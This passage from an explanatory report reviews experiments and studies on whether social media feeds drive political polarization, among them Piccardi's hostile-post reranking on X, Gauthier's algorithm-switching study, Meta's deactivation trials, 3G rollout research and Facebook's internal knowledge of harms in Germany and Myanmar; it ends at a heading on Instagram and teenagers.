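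A likely reason is that people who leave Facebook spend more time with whoever is nearby. In a town with only one ethnic group, Facebook may be one of the few places where people meet members of another. The study was small and measured attitudes toward ethnic groups, not political parties, so its result does not apply directly to Democrats and Republicans. But it shows why a platform's effect depends on what people would do without it.

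### Moving only the hostile posts

All these experiments changed feeds broadly. A chronological feed drops some angry posts, but it also drops holiday photos and raises the share of untrustworthy news. If hostile posts polarize people, a better test is to move only those posts.

That was the idea behind *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, which *Science* published in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed each time they opened X on a computer, so the researchers did not need X's permission. A language model then checked every political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up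 about a tenth of the average feed.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign. For the first three days the extension changed nothing, and for the next seven it reordered the feeds of the treated participants. There were two separate experiments, with 1,256 people in all:

- With 727 people, the researchers tested pushing hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 percent.
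- With 529 people, they tested inserting extra hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics, which raised exposure by 23 percent.

Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 points warmer on the feeling thermometer than their comparison group did. People who had seen more rated it 2.48 points colder. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Most participants (74 percent) said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably few guessed the purpose and answered to please the researchers.

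Each result alone is statistically fragile. The true effect of removing hostile posts could plausibly be between 0.15 and 4.06 points, and the range for adding them also stops just short of zero. The finding is more convincing because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted.

The sample was also unusual because it included only people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political and who were willing to use X in a browser with third-party software running. On average, about a third of the posts they saw were about politics or social issues. The effect would presumably be smaller for people who see less political content.

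### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own feeds in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, whereas Piccardi and colleagues tested feeds they had made themselves. The 2026 study made use of the choice X gives people between its ranked "For you" feed, which is the default, and a chronological feed called "Following". Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the ranked feed and 24 percent used the chronological one.

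In the summer of 2023 the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 active American users, of whom 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. Within each of these groups, the researchers compared people who were switched to the other feed with people who stayed. About 85 percent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

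Switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one moved political opinions to the right. People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration, inflation and crime. About 25 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21.

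Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The same index changed by 0.017 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This part of the experiment had three times as many people, so a small sample can't explain the result. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that this asymmetry was their most striking finding and that they had not expected it (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026).

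Affective polarization barely changed. The researchers combined it with party identification in a single measure, which changed by −0.004 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on and by 0.002 when they switched it off. So X's feed made some people more conservative on particular questions without making them like the other party any less.

The sample was too small to test reliably who changed most, but Republicans and independents seem to account for nearly all of the change. Democrats' views hardly changed, although the algorithm showed them more conservative posts too.

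#### Why switching it off changed nothing

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. They compared the first 100 posts in both versions of participants' feeds. The ranked version had about 20 percent more conservative posts but only 3 percent more liberal ones. It also had 27 percent more posts by political activists and 58 percent fewer by news organizations.

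People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. If they later returned to a chronological feed, they would still see those activists' posts. People who had used the algorithm for years before the study would already have been following such accounts, and switching it off for seven weeks did not change whom they followed.

To check this, Gauthier and colleagues looked at what participants' chronological feeds contained at the end of the study, whichever feed they had been using. Any difference between these feeds had to come from the accounts people followed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment.

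This is good evidence that the algorithm changed whom people followed, but weaker evidence that following those accounts changed their opinions, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to follow them. Someone whose views had moved right for another reason might also start following conservative activists. And only 599 participants supplied data on their feeds at the end.

The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups of users. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and more of them used X for serious news. The result stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. A wish for control, for example, might lead a person both to avoid the algorithm and to react to it differently.

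### How much two points is

Piccardi and colleagues compared their result with the long-run decline in how warmly Americans feel about the other party. By their calculation, 2.11 points on the thermometer equals about three years of that decline and 2.48 points equals 3.6 years, which implies a decline of roughly 0.7 points a year.

Some of the null results look less negligible when expressed in the same way, as years of growth in polarization. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. The last column of this table converts effects in standard deviations to years by dividing them by that figure. For Piccardi and colleagues' results, it uses their own conversion.

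| Experiment | Change | Effect on affective polarization | Years of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott, Gentzkow and two others | Left Facebook in 2018 | −0.06 s.d. (not significant) | 2.9 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Left Facebook in 2020 | −0.031 s.d. (not significant) | 1.5 |
| Allcott and colleagues | Left Instagram in 2020 | −0.030 s.d. (not significant) | 1.4 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Saw fewer hostile posts on X | Other party 2.11 points warmer | 3 |
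| Piccardi and colleagues | Saw more hostile posts on X | Other party 2.48 points colder | 3.6 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Switched X's algorithm on | −0.004 s.d. (not significant) | 0.2 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. Piccardi and colleagues measured only feelings towards the other party, the deactivation studies measured gaps between the parties, and the figure for X's algorithm includes party identification. Still, the table shows that results described as "no effect" and "three years of polarization" can be fairly close. If the standard deviation on the thermometer is 25 points, as in the example near the start of this report, 2.11 points is about 0.08 s.d. The 2020 data on leaving Facebook are compatible with an effect of up to 0.062 s.d.

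Converting effects into years can also make them seem larger than they are. The trend is a change across a whole country over decades, while the two points are a difference between groups on the day after a one-week experiment, which does not show a lasting reversal of three years of polarization. In years, the plausible effect of seeing fewer hostile posts also ranges widely, from a few months of the trend to nearly six years.

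### Why the results differ

#### The posts that moved

The best explanation for most of the disagreement is that the experiments moved different posts. Reducing like-minded sources on Facebook only cut uncivil posts from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of what people saw, or about one fewer a day. Piccardi and colleagues' extension pushed down an average of 85 hostile posts a day per person, with a median of 22. The definitions of "uncivil" and "hostile" differ, but not by enough to explain a gap that large.

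Outside researchers disagree about whether the studies conflict. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello says the hostile-posts experiment directly challenges the chronological-feed study. Walter Quattrociocchi, also a computer scientist, thinks the experiment helps to reconcile the earlier findings, because changing how much animosity people see has a measurable effect even though changing how much they see of each side often does little.

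Quattrociocchi's reading fits the numbers better. The chronological feed is the hardest result to reconcile with it, because that feed cut uncivil posts on Facebook by almost half and still had no effect on how people felt about the other side. But only about 3% of posts were uncivil to begin with, so the cut removed few of them, and the chronological feed also showed people more material from untrustworthy sources.

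The hostile-posts experiment shows that hostile posts make people colder towards the other party, but the difference in content also means it doesn't show that X's own algorithm adds enough of them to have a noticeable effect. The ranked tweets in the February 2023 audit of Twitter were more hostile, yet when Gauthier and colleagues had people use the ranked feed for seven weeks that summer, the effect on affective polarization was practically zero. The eight-week Bluesky experiment didn't detect a change in people's own positions on issues either.

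#### Switching on and switching off

All the Meta experiments took something away from people who had often used the platforms for years. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the project found no political effects because the algorithm had already influenced these people, and the accounts it had led them to follow stayed in their feeds.

This objection is serious for opinions about policy, because it means nobody can conclude from a null result in 2020 that Facebook's algorithm never influenced what people think. It explains much less about affective polarization. Switching the algorithm on did not raise affective polarization on X in the first place, so there was no effect for the followed accounts to preserve. The deactivation results also count against the objection. People who leave Facebook stop seeing the accounts they follow, including any the algorithm recommended, and in 2020 their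 feelings about the other party still barely changed.

The hostile-posts experiment suggests the same thing. Reducing hostile posts had about as large an effect as adding them, so people's feelings toward the other side can improve as well as worsen, at least over a week. This is compatible with Gauthier and colleagues' mechanism, because the extension pushed hostile posts down even when they came from accounts the person followed, whereas a chronological feed would have left those posts in.

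Party feeling may also change more slowly than opinions on the news. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from the University of St.Gallen, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change. But slowness can't be the whole explanation, because a large enough change in hostile content shifted party feeling within seven days.

#### Meta's emergency measures

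Another problem with the Meta studies emerged after publication. Around the 2020 election, Facebook made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that these changes overlapped with the chronological-feed experiment and that the original paper had not reported them. The study had therefore compared the chronological feed with a version of the normal feed that contained less misinformation than usual.

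Using separate data from Meta, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent during this period. The original study had found that the normal feed showed 40.9 percent less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24 percent fall and affected only the normal feed throughout the experiment, the normal feed without them would have shown only about 22 percent less. This suggests that the emergency changes could account for nearly half of the difference, but the calculation is rough because the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently and their periods do not match exactly.

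Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that the results might have been different with another ranking system as the comparison. This fair but general caution did not mention that the ranking system had changed partway through the experiment. *Science* published the criticism along with an editorial. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editorial said Meta's emergency efforts may have swayed the paper's conclusions.

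The criticism mainly weakens the claim that Facebook's normal algorithm protects people from misinformation. It bears less directly on polarization, because Bagchi and colleagues measured what people saw, not how they felt. They argue that other results could be affected too if people who see more misinformation also see more partisan news. In that case, an ordinary feed might have polarized people slightly more than the one in the study did.

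This objection applies much less to the deactivation result. The shift in exposure that Bagchi and colleagues found began on 3 November, election day, and Meta reactivated the accounts the next day. Some of the emergency changes may have come earlier, since most of their dates are not public, but most of their visible effect came after the experiment ended.

#### Platform and time

About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw in 2020. The same change in ranking can therefore alter the political content a person sees much more on X than on Facebook. The direction of the effect may also be specific to X. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promoted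 whatever was most engaging, which happened to be conservative in that place and year, and that elsewhere it could favour other views.

Longer experiments did not find bigger effects. Three months of a different Facebook feed had no measurable effect on how people felt about the parties, while one week of seeing fewer hostile posts on X made people feel two points warmer towards the other party. Those participants were also less angry and sad while using X, but by the final survey that difference was no longer significant, while the warmer feelings had lasted. Piccardi and colleagues did not follow them any further, so the most important question about the result is still open, which is whether the two-point change faded within days or was the start of a much larger one.

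## Whether social media explains the long rise in polarization

In 1978 the average American with a party allegiance rated that party 27.4 points higher than the other one on the feeling thermometer. By 2020 the gap had roughly doubled to 56.3 points, as Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024), in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, calculated from decades of election surveys. Experiments on feeds can't show how much of this rise social media caused, because they last only weeks and everyone in them lives in a country that has had such platforms for years.

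If leaving Facebook for five weeks undid all of its past effect on people's feelings about the parties, Facebook would account for at most about 6 percent of the rise in polarization since 1978. The largest reduction compatible with the 2020 deactivation data was 0.062 standard deviations, while the rise was 1.08 standard deviations. The percentage is rough because the two studies measured polarization differently. Most of the dispute is about whether it is reasonable to assume that five weeks away would undo the whole effect.

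### The sceptics' case

In *Scapegoating the Algorithm* (2025), the philosopher Dan Williams doubts that social media is a major cause of political trends. He argues that if it were, people's attitudes should change dramatically when their use of it changes, and in the best experiments they don't. The essay covers a wider American crisis, including distrust of institutions and belief in falsehoods, but much of it concerns polarization.

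Williams first argues that polarization began rising before social media existed. Hostility between the parties was unusually low in the middle of the twentieth century, partly because both had an interest in preserving racial segregation in the South. Then the Democrats embraced civil rights, the Republicans courted white voters who opposed integration, and party allegiance gradually came to match race, religion and place. In 1987 the Reagan administration ended the fairness doctrine, which had required broadcasters to treat controversial topics without bias. Rush Limbaugh's conservative radio show went national a year later, and Fox News and MSNBC followed in the 1990s, years before Facebook launched in 2004.

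The rise began early but got steeper after 2000. Boxell and colleagues estimate that the American gap grew by 2.8 points a decade before 2000 and by 9.3 points a decade afterwards, so about three quarters of the increase came after 2000. If the earlier pace had continued, the gap would have grown by about 6 points in the next twenty years instead of nearly 19. Social media may explain the other 13 points, but so may other changes in American politics in those years. The researchers set the break at 2000, before Facebook existed, and had only five American surveys after it.

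Polarization rose more among older Americans than younger ones, even though older Americans were less likely to use social media, which is hard to explain if the platforms caused the rise. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?*, combined nine measures of polarization, such as thermometer ratings and how often people vote for the same party for president and Congress. Between 1996 and 2012, their index rose by 0.38 among Americans aged 75 and over, but by only 0.05 among those under 40. In 2012, fewer than 20 percent of the older group used social media, compared with 80 percent of the younger one. The published version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, found the same pattern when comparing people over 65 with people under 40.

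Older people could have become polarized in other ways. Williams points out that traditional media still supply much of Americans' political information, and that 57 percent of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents regularly get news from Fox.

#### Twelve countries

Sceptics also compare countries. Social media spread across the rich democracies at roughly the same time, so if it were enough on its own to polarize a society, all of them should have become more polarized. Williams notes that affective polarization fell in half of the twelve countries studied by Boxell and colleagues. The table shows their estimates in thermometer points per decade. The first surveys date from between 1967 and 1993, depending on the country.

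| Country | Whole period | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −2.4 |

The second column weakens the sceptics' argument considerably. Williams writes that polarization fell in half the countries even while social media was spreading, but after 2000 it clearly fell only in Germany. In Japan and Sweden, the overall decline comes from earlier years, and polarization later rose. The post-2000 figures are uncertain, though, because some countries had only three surveys in that period, and only the American and German trends are statistically significant.

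Boxell and colleagues also checked which other trends accompanied polarization. Countries where online news grew faster did not clearly polarize faster. Polarization was most strongly associated with growing distance between the parties' politicians and with growth in the non-white share of the population. With only twelve countries, such comparisons can miss a real cause or suggest a false one.

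Even a clear difference between countries would show only that social media doesn't polarize every society equally. It might polarize mainly those where politics is already a contest between two parties. Williams reasons similarly about education, noting that many countries have a political divide between graduates and other voters but that America's two-party system makes it more bitter.

Williams raises a similar puzzle within the United States, where belief in false claims and distrust of experts are concentrated on the right even though the platforms don't run separate algorithms for liberals and conservatives. But the same algorithm can affect people differently. In the 2023 experiment on X, switching to the ranked feed seemed to move Republicans and independents to the right and hardly affected Democrats.

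### What happened as the internet arrived

The broadest evidence on the other side is a systematic review of 496 articles, which Williams also cites. The reviewers searched for studies up to September 2021 and recorded whether greater use of digital media was associated with outcomes that help or harm democracy. Most of the articles on polarization linked greater use to more polarization, and the results for populism and distrust of institutions were similar. But greater use was also associated with more political participation and, less consistently, more political knowledge.

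The helpful associations came mostly from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the harmful ones mostly from Europe and the United States. This split may partly reflect local conditions, since losing trust in the government can damage a working democracy but may be a sensible reaction when the government is corrupt.

The review is better evidence of a pattern than of a cause, because only 24 of its articles offered causal evidence. Most of those did point in the same direction as the rest, but counting how many articles point each way doesn't measure the size of an effect. The review also defined "digital media" to include any kind of internet access, and it doesn't cover the Meta experiments, which appeared after its search ended.

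Stronger evidence comes from places that got faster internet at different times. Lelkes, Sood and Iyengar used differences in state rules on laying cables, which affect the cost of building broadband networks. In *The Hostile Audience*, they found that broadband access increased hostility between partisans in surveys from 2004 to 2008. People with access also consumed more partisan media, which the researchers consider a likely cause. Social media was too new in those years to have been the main reason, so the result suggests that the internet could polarize people even without engagement-based feeds.

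*Mobile Internet and Political Polarization* (Melnikov, 2023) tracks the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks on which people could comfortably browse the web. The data cover about 1.8 million Americans in 31,499 ZIP codes between 2008 and 2017. After 3G arrived, residents of Democratic counties became more liberal, and residents of strongly Republican counties became more conservative. In Republican-leaning counties, the Republican share of the House vote rose by 4.5 percentage points.

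Companies might have built 3G first in places that were already changing, so Melnikov ran several checks. Views didn't begin to shift before 3G arrived. The older 2G network, which carried calls and texts, had no such effect. Lightning damages phone masts and slows construction, so Melnikov also compared counties by how often lightning strikes them and found similar results.

Melnikov estimates that 3G could account for 11.3 percent of the growth in polarization of people's self-described views between 2008 and 2018, 34.8 percent of the growth in polarization over policy, and 37.7 percent of the growth in polarization in voting. These shares are substantial, but they measure how many people agreed with the dominant party in their county, not how much they disliked the other side. The effect on self-described views was also weaker in Republican counties, where it reversed in the first years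 of the Trump presidency.

Melnikov found that 3G polarized mainly people over 40. This partly answers the age puzzle, because older people might use the internet less but react to it more. It doesn't show what happened to people over 75, since the over-40 group also includes many middle-aged people who were online every day.

Mobile internet is also not the same thing as social media. Melnikov wrote in the abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Mobile internet and political polarization* (2021), that the increase in polarization "largely did not take place among social media users". Active users in both parties moved towards the Democrats, and less active ones moved towards the Republicans. The 2023 abstract omits this and emphasizes misinformation websites among Republicans and traditional news among Democrats. The blog's guess is that mobile internet polarized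 the left and that the right then reacted to the left.

Studies outside the United States point to a broader political effect. Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya found that 3G mobile internet in Europe moved votes from governing parties to populist ones but did not help other opposition parties. It also helped expose real corruption and lowered confidence in government, except in the few least corrupt countries, where confidence rose. This difference between countries helps explain why the review's results vary so much from place to place.

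### Effects that reach everyone

If the guess in the blog is right, mobile internet changed people who hardly used it. Experiments that assign individuals to different feeds would miss this effect. A simple example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose people in a country rate their own party 40 points higher than the other one. A social network arrives, and reading it widens this gap by 1 point for each user. Politicians also discover that insults spread well on the network, so they become ruder everywhere, including on television and in parliament. This widens the gap by another 10 points for everyone. The gap is now 51 points for users and 50 for non-users.

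Researchers then pay a random group of users to leave. Those who stay remain at 51, while those who leave fall only to 50, because they no longer read the network but still hear the politicians. The experiment correctly finds that leaving reduces the gap by 1 point. It would be wrong to conclude that the network added only 1 point to the country's polarization, because it added another 10 through the politicians, whom both groups still hear.

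*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares this to testing whether high demand for electricity causes blackouts. If engineers raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails. If they raise it at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. In both cases, the substations with raised demand fare the same as the others, so the engineers might wrongly conclude that demand doesn't cause blackouts. One of the paper's co-authors also led the review of 496 articles.

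Solving this problem would require assigning whole networks of friends and family, or whole societies, to a single condition. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no social media experiment that had assigned whole networks this way, and assigning whole societies is impossible.

Defenders of a large effect also object to inferring what a platform did from what happens when people leave it. Someone who has used the language app Duolingo for years and stops for a week will still speak the language. Gauthier and colleagues raised the same objection to the Meta studies, but in their seven-week experiment, turning on X's ranking didn't increase affective polarization either. To fit that result, a large effect would have to take longer than seven weeks or reach people outside their own feeds.

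#### Politicians, journalists and norms

There is some evidence that platforms changed how politicians behave. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a study which found that incivility among American politicians rose 23 percent and attributed the rise partly to the approval their rude tweets received. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) reports that European politicians complained to Facebook of a "structural incentive to engage in attack politics".

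Platforms may also have changed who gets elected. The Royal Economic Society's *Internet and political outcomes* (2026) summarizes a lecture in which the economist Ekaterina Zhuravskaya said that the incumbency advantage in US congressional elections had fallen from about 11 percentage points to about 3, and that it fell sooner where mobile broadband came earlier. Challengers became better known and could raise money more easily. Changes in who gets elected also affect people who never go online, although greater turnover needn't make politics more hostile.

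Social media may also affect polarization in a third way, by changing what people believe about each other. The psychologist Jay Van Bavel argues in *Beware the Funhouse Mirror* (2026) that platforms amplify a small number of extreme voices and so mislead people about what most others think. The Bluesky experiment supports part of this argument, since people on the engagement-based feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other party. Journalists who read such feeds could pass the same impression on to people who don't read them.

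### A possible effect and an actual one

Social media could therefore have had a large effect that experiments would miss, but this doesn't show that it did. If politicians in the invented country had become ruder because of cable television instead, the people who stayed on the network would still have a gap of 51 points and those who left would have a gap of 50. The experiment would give the same small result whether the network or cable television was responsible, so that result is no more evidence for one explanation than for the other.

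Boxell and colleagues suggested that young people polarized online might influence their elders directly, or indirectly through the politicians they choose and the positions that news media take. But in a brief for the Cato Institute, they wrote that these spillovers would have to be quite large relative to the internet's direct effect for the internet to be the main cause. In their data, the polarization index rose more than seven times as much among people over 75 as among people under 40, who would have received both the direct effect and most of the indirect one. If the internet was the main cause, either the indirect effect was much stronger on older people or something else limited polarization among the young.

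Researchers can look for some spillovers by comparing communities. *Socializing Alone* (Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) compares American counties, using a dispute between Facebook and Google. New Facebook users could find friends by importing their email contacts, but this did not work for Gmail contacts from November 2010 to April 2012. The dispute made it easier for people in some counties, and harder for people in others, to connect with people in distant places that were socially and politically similar to their own. The resulting differences in online friendships were still there in 2020.

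People in counties that ended up with more similar connections spent more time on Facebook and less time socializing in person. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity reduced visits to bars and restaurants by about 25 percent. Residents of these counties also became somewhat less likely to call themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans, the opposite of what should have happened if echo chambers drive polarization.

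So a study designed to find lasting effects on whole communities found a large effect on social life but none of the expected kind on partisanship. It tested only one feature of social media, the similarity of people's online friends. It also couldn't detect effects that were the same in every county, such as those of a ruder presidential campaign. The 3G studies share this second limitation, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that 3G networks don't spread at random and may change people's lives in ways unrelated to the media they carry.

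### Where the two sides agree

Careful authors on both sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Williams accepts that platforms "may accelerate worrying trends", amplify fringe voices and help to radicalize people. Williams has very high confidence that social media isn't the only cause of America's troubles, but only moderately strong confidence that it isn't the primary one. According to a summary of the companion essay *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), Williams goes further and argues that platforms removed the older media's elite gatekeepers and made widespread but marginalized opinions visible. That would be a large effect on society even if platforms changed few people's minds.

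Jesse Shapiro, who worked on both the age study and the comparison of countries, told Brown University (2017) that the age findings "don't rule out that the internet has played some role". Hendrix and Barrett, who strongly criticize Meta, call it a straw man to say that serious critics consider the company the primary source of political discord. They quote a 2021 research review that called social media "unlikely to be the main driver" of polarization but "often a key facilitator". Guriev, Melnikov and colleagues conclude in *Mobile Broadband Accountability, Populism, and Misinformation* (2025) that mobile broadband widened partisan divides but that new technologies don't determine political outcomes in advance.

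Both sides can therefore say that social media accelerated a division with older causes. That may be enough for the argument about AI, since a technology that worsens an existing problem can justify an early response. But "accelerated" could mean anything from a trivial contribution to a third or more of the rise in polarization, which is what Melnikov attributes to mobile internet for voting and policy views. None of these authors estimates the share due to social media alone. Matthew Gentzkow, who worked on the trend studies and the deactivation experiments, told Hendrix and Barrett that researchers "can't roll back the clock" to see a world without Facebook.

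## What companies knew, and why outsiders learned it late

Facebook's staff could experiment on its users and see data that outside researchers could not. The staff found signs of several harms years before the public heard about them.

| Harm | First signs | When the company had evidence | When outsiders had it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist groups on Facebook | By 2016 | 2016 | May 2020 | 4 years |
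| Angrier posts after Facebook's 2018 ranking change | 2018 | Autumn 2018 | September 2021 | 3 years |
| Violence in Myanmar | 2012 | November 2012, from local activists | Activists by 2012, UN investigators by March 2018 | 5 years from the first warning to the UN's finding |
| Teenagers' mental health on Instagram | Disputed | November 2019 | September 2021 | 2 years |

Myanmar is the odd one out, because there outsiders knew first and told the company.

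### Extremist groups and angrier politics

In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, studied large German political groups on the platform and found extremist content thriving in more than a third of them. Lee reported in a presentation that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups. The public learned of this four years later, when the Wall Street Journal published *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), an investigation based on internal documents and interviews.

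The 64 percent figure shows how people reached these groups, but not how many would have found them anyway or whether joining made anyone more extreme. Still, Facebook could have stopped recommending such groups at any time. It stopped recommending political groups altogether as an emergency measure around the 2020 election, and only afterwards decided to make this permanent, according to its 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*.

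Facebook teams working on divisiveness in 2017 and 2018 found that a small number of hyperactive users, who were far more partisan than average, had an outsized influence on what spread. Someone who reacted to 1,500 posts counted for much more in the ranking than someone who reacted to 15. One team proposed reducing the spread of posts these users favoured. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, worried that this would be unfair to publishers with enthusiastic followers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, approved the change but cut its strength by 80 percent, and people briefed on the meeting said he asked the team not to bring him anything like it again.

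Executives also had a political reason for caution. Some of the proposals would have affected conservative publishers most, at a time when conservatives were accusing the company of bias.

A second set of documents concerned Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which gave more weight to comments and reshares. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported that many users told the company that summer that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were now the ones that went viral. Peretti had a business interest in criticizing the change, because it had reduced BuzzFeed's traffic.

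In April 2019, Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team blamed the new ranking for its shift from half negative posts to 80 percent negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. This is some of the best evidence that ranking changed how politicians behave, but it rests on the parties' own accounts, and a party that has become more negative has a reason to blame the algorithm.

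Staff had a partial remedy, which was to remove the new formula's extra credit for downstream interactions. Early tests showed that this reduced the spread of false content. Facebook removed the credit for political and health posts in spring 2020. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change to other posts if it meant a material loss of interactions.

Facebook replied to both reports. In *Investments to Fight Polarization*, Rosen (2020), the executive in charge of integrity, wrote that the Journal had picked out a couple of rejected ideas and ignored dozens of measures the company did take, such as fact-checking and limits on which groups it recommends. The complaint is fair, since the story was built mainly on defeated proposals. But the first measure against division on Rosen's list was the 2018 ranking change. A year before this reply, Facebook's own researchers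 had reported that the change was making political parties more negative.

The 2021 memo instead denied that Facebook was the chief cause of polarization, using the same arguments about timing and other countries as sceptics such as Williams. The leaked documents don't contradict this. They show that the company knew its ranking rewarded hostile posts, but nobody at Facebook seems to have measured how much those posts added to the country's divisions.

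### Violence in Myanmar and Germany

Myanmar is a mostly Buddhist country whose authorities have long persecuted the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing and burning in Rakhine State that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Most internet users in Myanmar went online mainly through Facebook, and extremist monks and army officers had used it to spread hatred of Muslims.

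Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) lists the warnings Facebook received. The first came in November 2012, when Htaike Htaike Aung, who worked for a local technology charity, raised hate speech with one of the company's policy directors at a conference in Azerbaijan. In July 2014 a rumour on Facebook that two Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman led to deadly riots in Mandalay. Aid workers tried to alert the company through a private Facebook group and got no answer. When the government then blocked Facebook, Matt Schissler, an academic in Yangon, contacted the company about the block and heard back immediately.

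In March 2015 Schissler told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could contribute to a genocide. Two months later David Madden, who ran a technology organization in Yangon, told them that Facebook might play the role radio had played in Rwanda. Madden repeated the warning in January 2017, seven months before the army's campaign.

Facebook responded in small ways. It translated its rules into Burmese and supported "flower speech" stickers that users could post under hateful messages. The stickers may have spread those messages to more people, apparently because the ranking system counted each sticker as engagement.

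Amnesty International wants Meta to compensate the Rohingya, and much of its account comes from the people who gave the warnings. But the account includes names and dates, and Facebook later conceded the main point. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, chair of the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar, said that social media had played a "determining role" (Reuters, *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis*, 2018). That November, six years after the first warning, Warofka (2018) accepted on Facebook's behalf, in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, that the company had not done enough before that year to stop people using the platform to incite violence.

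Lack of information can't explain most of that delay. Within a year of deciding to act, Facebook hired 99 reviewers who could read Burmese. Of the hate speech it acted on in Myanmar, the share its systems found before a user reported it rose from 13 percent in late 2017 to 63 percent in the third quarter of 2018.

In 2020 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that Facebook itself found about 94 percent of the hate speech it took down. That figure left out the hate speech Facebook missed. An internal document from 2019 estimated that the company acted on about 2 percent of the hate speech on the platform. Both figures can be true, but a senator who heard only the first would have had a very misleading picture.

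It is harder to say how much of the violence Facebook caused. The United Nations mission's written report of September 2018 was more cautious than its chairman's statements. The investigators called the role of social media "significant" and Facebook's response "slow and ineffective", but said that the extent to which posts had led to real violence still needed independent examination. They regretted that Facebook could not give them data on hate speech in Myanmar.

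Better evidence of causation comes from Germany. For *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz counted weekly attacks on refugees in each municipality between 2015 and 2017. They also counted posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in places with heavy Facebook use than in otherwise similar places.

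This could have happened even if Facebook had no effect. A crime by a refugee, for example, might prompt both angry posts and attacks, and places with many Facebook users might react more strongly for other reasons. So Müller and Schwarz looked at weeks when the local internet failed or Facebook went down. People could still follow the news on television and in newspapers, but they couldn't read the posts. The link between posts and attacks largely disappeared in those weeks.

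The study is good evidence that Facebook can help turn existing hostility into violence. But an outage removes the whole platform, so the result doesn't show that ranking was to blame. It also doesn't show how much Facebook contributed to the violence in Myanmar, where the army organized most of the killing.

### Teenagers and Instagram

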